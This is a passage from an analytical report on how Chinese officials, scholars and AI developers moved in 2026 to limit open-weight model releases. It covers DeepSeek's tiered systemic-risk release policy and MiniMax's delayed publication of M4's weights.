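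The commitments that ABC News reports do not cover open-weight releases, safety tests, distillation or access to chips. The agreement did not stop Washington from acting on its own. Washington banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies less than a month after Xi's visit ended and restricted foreign data centres a month after that.

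## Chinese limits on open release, May to December 2026

While American officials looked for ways to keep Chinese models out, Chinese officials, scholars and companies discussed which models should leave China. Officials had encouraged open release in 2025. That April a brief on the Commerce Ministry's website, *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次”* (2025), urged China to make full use of the open-source trend in AI. In December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues warned that government support for open weights might not last. By the end of 2026 the ministry had discussed limits with three leading developers, and several companies had attached conditions to their releases.

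### From a court round table to the Commerce Ministry

In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held a round table where scholars discussed open-weight models. According to Cheung and Wang, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty and worried about losing control of them after release.

Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control at the same meeting:

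1. Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would only have to file details with a regulator.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
3. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed, or developers could open it only within a strictly controlled scope.

Chen's tiers depend on how important a technology is to the country rather than how dangerous it is, so a model could fall into the third tier because it gives Chinese industry a lead, even if it refuses every harmful request. Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, proposed something closer to a safety rule, a "negative list" that would bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Most strong models can now find software flaws, so the last item, if applied literally,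 would stop nearly all open release at the frontier.

Reuters reported on 7 July that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Officials also suggested making it a national security offence to leak or steal AI technology. ByteDance keeps its main models closed, so the ministry was probably considering limits on more than published weights.

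In a speech in Shanghai ten days later, Xi Jinping offered to share AI with developing countries but also called for tighter security measures. The speech gave a political direction but did not stop any release. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. By then Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the case for tiers to a general audience.

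| Step | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before a company offers a model to the Chinese public | Before 2026 | Law |
| Chen's three tiers | May 2026 | Scholar's proposal |
| Huang's negative list | 2026 | Scholar's proposal |
| Limits on the most advanced models | Reported 7 July 2026 | Under discussion between the ministry and companies |
| Xi's speech in Shanghai | 17 July 2026 | Political direction |
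| Yuyuan Tantian's explanation of tiers | Late July 2026 | State media commentary |
| DeepSeek's release policy | 3 December 2026 | Company rule |

China also has a "Model Law on Artificial Intelligence", but it has no legal force. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote it as a suggestion to legislators. Cheung and Wang concluded in August that Beijing was converging on tiered governance but had not yet legislated it, and there is little sign that this had changed by early December. The court's involvement can make Chen's plan look more official than it is, but a round table has no power to make law.

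### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, meaning the risk of severe, large-scale harm. The company promised to keep releasing open weights, which it says speed up research, let outsiders inspect models and let users keep their data local. But it now decides separately whether to offer a model as a hosted service and whether to publish its weights.

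The policy covers four domains:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves without human direction

In each domain, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in that release channel reduce the risk enough. The last answer can differ between channels because DeepSeek's filters stay on its servers. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will run its tests without those filters, in all four domains, on every model it intends to publish. Concordia AI had shown days earlier how much difference the filters made.

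Removing the filters does not reproduce the worst case, because someone who downloads a model can also undo its refusal training. The evaluators would need to test a copy with that training removed. Otherwise, a reassuring finding about what the model tends to do could stop being true soon after release.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the three resulting tiers.

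| Tier | How the model compares in that domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict protections, tests without filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
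| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | No release unless a red-line analysis finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek must record internally; the committee must also approve |

A red line is an outcome that a developer treats as unacceptable. DeepSeek takes its red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews. For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will prefer protections that still work after release, which favours removing dangerous training data over adding filters.

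DeepSeek assigns the tier separately in each domain, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore still be L3 for hacking. This is sensible, because a model that does poorly on unrelated tasks can still help an attacker break into a network.

If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can suspend the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Its ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek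 promises to keep the staff who evaluate models organizationally independent of those who release them, but the committee includes people from both groups, and nobody outside the company is guaranteed a vote.

For each model, DeepSeek will document which risks it assessed, summarise the results and give its reasons for release. It relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish its safety-margin analyses for L3 models. Outsiders will therefore learn that DeepSeek found a margin, but may not learn its size or how DeepSeek measured it. ChinaTechNews points out that European companies may still have to run their own tests before using the weights in high-risk applications.

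The licence terms are also unclear. DeepSeek says its licence and acceptable use terms cover the harms in the four domains, but it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which does not prohibit any use. Either DeepSeek will add conditions for some models or the terms will bind only customers of its hosted service.

刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises of this kind when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The policy gives outsiders a limited way to check, because they could see whether a model was released without the promised statement.

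### How a rival's release moves the threshold

The boundary between L1 and L2 is relative to other models. Suppose evaluators could score every model's hacking ability out of 100, and the strongest open-weight model scored 60 and the leading closed model 80. A new DeepSeek model that scored 59 would be L1, while one that scored 69 would be L2 and would need the extra analysis and approval.

If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 70, the DeepSeek model at 69 becomes L1, even though it is as useful to an attacker as before and the policy has not changed. The upper boundary likewise moves when a closed developer releases a stronger model.

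| Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | DeepSeek's new model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 59 | L1 |
| 60 | 80 | 69 | L2 |
| 70 | 80 | 69 | L1 |
| 70 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| 70 | 90 | 82 | L2 |

The lower boundary can only rise, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek might even raise it with its own releases. If the committee approves an L2 model that scores 75, the next model could be compared with that one. OpenAI can also respond to rivals through its adjustment clause, but it has to announce when it does so, whereas DeepSeek's tiers shift without anyone deciding to change them.

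The red-line analysis limits this drift because it measures a model against a fixed outcome. Suppose the red line corresponds to a score of 65 and the strongest open-weight model scores 60. A DeepSeek model that scores 69 is then L2, the analysis finds it over the line, and DeepSeek holds it back. This protection is valuable because it should stop DeepSeek from being the first to publish a model that dangerous.

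It may not stop DeepSeek from being the second. Once a rival has published a model at 70, the same DeepSeek model is L1 and needs neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval. DeepSeek could then argue, as OpenAI does, that its own release adds little risk, and the same objections would apply. A second free model would also increase competition between hosts, lowering prices and attracting more users.

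Other parts of the policy could still prevent the release of the L1 model. It has to pass an ordinary safety assessment, including the tests without filters, and DeepSeek says it will not release any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. 程 also reports that DeepSeek's evaluators must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, so a series of small steps would show up in the cumulative figure. The outcome would then depend on the evaluators' willingness to block a model that the tier system has classed as routine.

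The drift matters less between L3 and L2 because both require a red-line analysis. A model that drops from L3 to L2 because a closed rival has improved is still held to a fixed test, and only the explicit requirement for a recorded safety margin no longer applies. DeepSeek could close most of the gap at L1 by running the red-line analysis on any model that comes near a red line, regardless of what its rivals have published.

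The threshold also gives other developers' caution some value. If they all hold back their strongest weights, DeepSeek's lower boundary stays where it is.

### MiniMax M4

On 3 December, the day DeepSeek published its policy, the Chinese developer MiniMax released its flagship model, M4, only as a hosted service. The company plans to publish the weights after its own staff and outside evaluators test the model's safety, which it hopes will take only a few weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). *MiniMax M4 출시* (박, 2026) adds that MiniMax had not set a date or published a licence. Two days after the launch, the testing company Artificial Analysis listed M4 as a closed model.

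MiniMax also reduced some of the public version's cybersecurity abilities. A separate Cyber edition will go only to approved security research institutions, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026). This resembles Anthropic's division between Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected partners. How well the restriction holds after the weights are released depends on whether MiniMax reduced those abilities through training or relied on filters.

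M4 also shows how publishing a model's weights could move DeepSeek's threshold for one skill but not another. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports that M4 scored 33% on a test of programming in large codebases, against 25% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On a test of command-line work, Kimi led by 68% to 56%. Hacking draws on both skills, though neither is one of DeepSeek's risk domains. Publishing M4's weights would probably raise the standard of comparison for hacking tasks that depend on reading a lot of code, but change it little for other hacking tasks.

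Z.ai had already delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August, before MiniMax's delay. The restrictions apply mainly to the strongest models. The day after the M4 launch, TechNode reported that Alibaba had openly released a much smaller Qwen4 model.

### Why the limits appeared in 2026

By late 2026, Chinese developers had good reasons to fear misuse. GLM-5.3 was far better at attacking software than earlier open-weight models, and criminals can use a published model against Chinese companies as easily as against foreign ones. In November, TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reported that an internal MiniMax model had helped discover attacks on experimental encryption schemes. MiniMax published the code, so it is hard to call the company generally cautious. But it then reduced the hacking abilities of a model it was selling,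 which probably lost it some paying customers and is hard to explain if it cared only about revenue.

The Commerce Ministry's motives look different, because export controls and penalties for leaks are ways to keep valuable technology in the country. Cheung and Wang expect that Beijing would confine the most sensitive models to domestic use. Such a rule could make dangerous models harder to get abroad, but it would not require developers to make any model refuse more requests, and Chinese users might still have access to the same models with the same weaknesses.

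American pressure came too late to have started the discussion. The Supreme People's Court held its round table in May, and Reuters reported the ministry's meetings two weeks before the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model. Later measures, such as October's ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies and November's chip rule, more plausibly influenced the companies' decisions. But American officials complained mostly about theft, data security and the use of American chips, which a developer can't address by testing its models without filters.

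European law fits DeepSeek's policy much better. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names nearly the same four risks, adding radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. The European Commission had been able to enforce the Act against developers such as DeepSeek since August. The evaluation group METR (2025) had also published a template for companies, based mainly on the EU code. DeepSeek may therefore have been preparing to comply with a law as well as imitating Western companies. Its red lines, however, come from a Chinese framework.

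Western developers had also become more cautious in the weeks before DeepSeek's announcement. 刘 reports that OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January. These announcements may have affected the date of DeepSeek's policy but are unlikely to have caused it, because DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI's assessment and set up its ethics committee by the time it published.

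Commercial interest is the hardest motive to rule out, because withholding weights for safety also protects hosted sales. While MiniMax is the only company with M4's weights, no other host can undercut its price of $3.10 per million output tokens. MiniMax may also need foreign hosts less than other Chinese developers do. MiniMax (2026) reports that M4 running on Huawei's 950DT chip delivers three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, at an output speed of 100 tokens a second. That figure compares two different models, and 박 notes that M4's advantage over other Chinese models on the Nvidia chip disappears above about 130 tokens a second. Still, a company that can serve customers cheaply on chips it can buy gives up more by publishing its weights.

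The commercial explanation is weaker for DeepSeek, which promised to keep publishing weights. If it had wanted to protect its hosted sales, it could have stopped, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3 Max. Fear of misuse and the approach of European enforcement explain its policy better. If the evaluations of MiniMax's M4 finish and its weights appear within weeks, as the company hopes, safety testing was probably the main reason for the delay. If MiniMax announces good results but keeps selling access without publishing the weights, the main reason was probably revenue.
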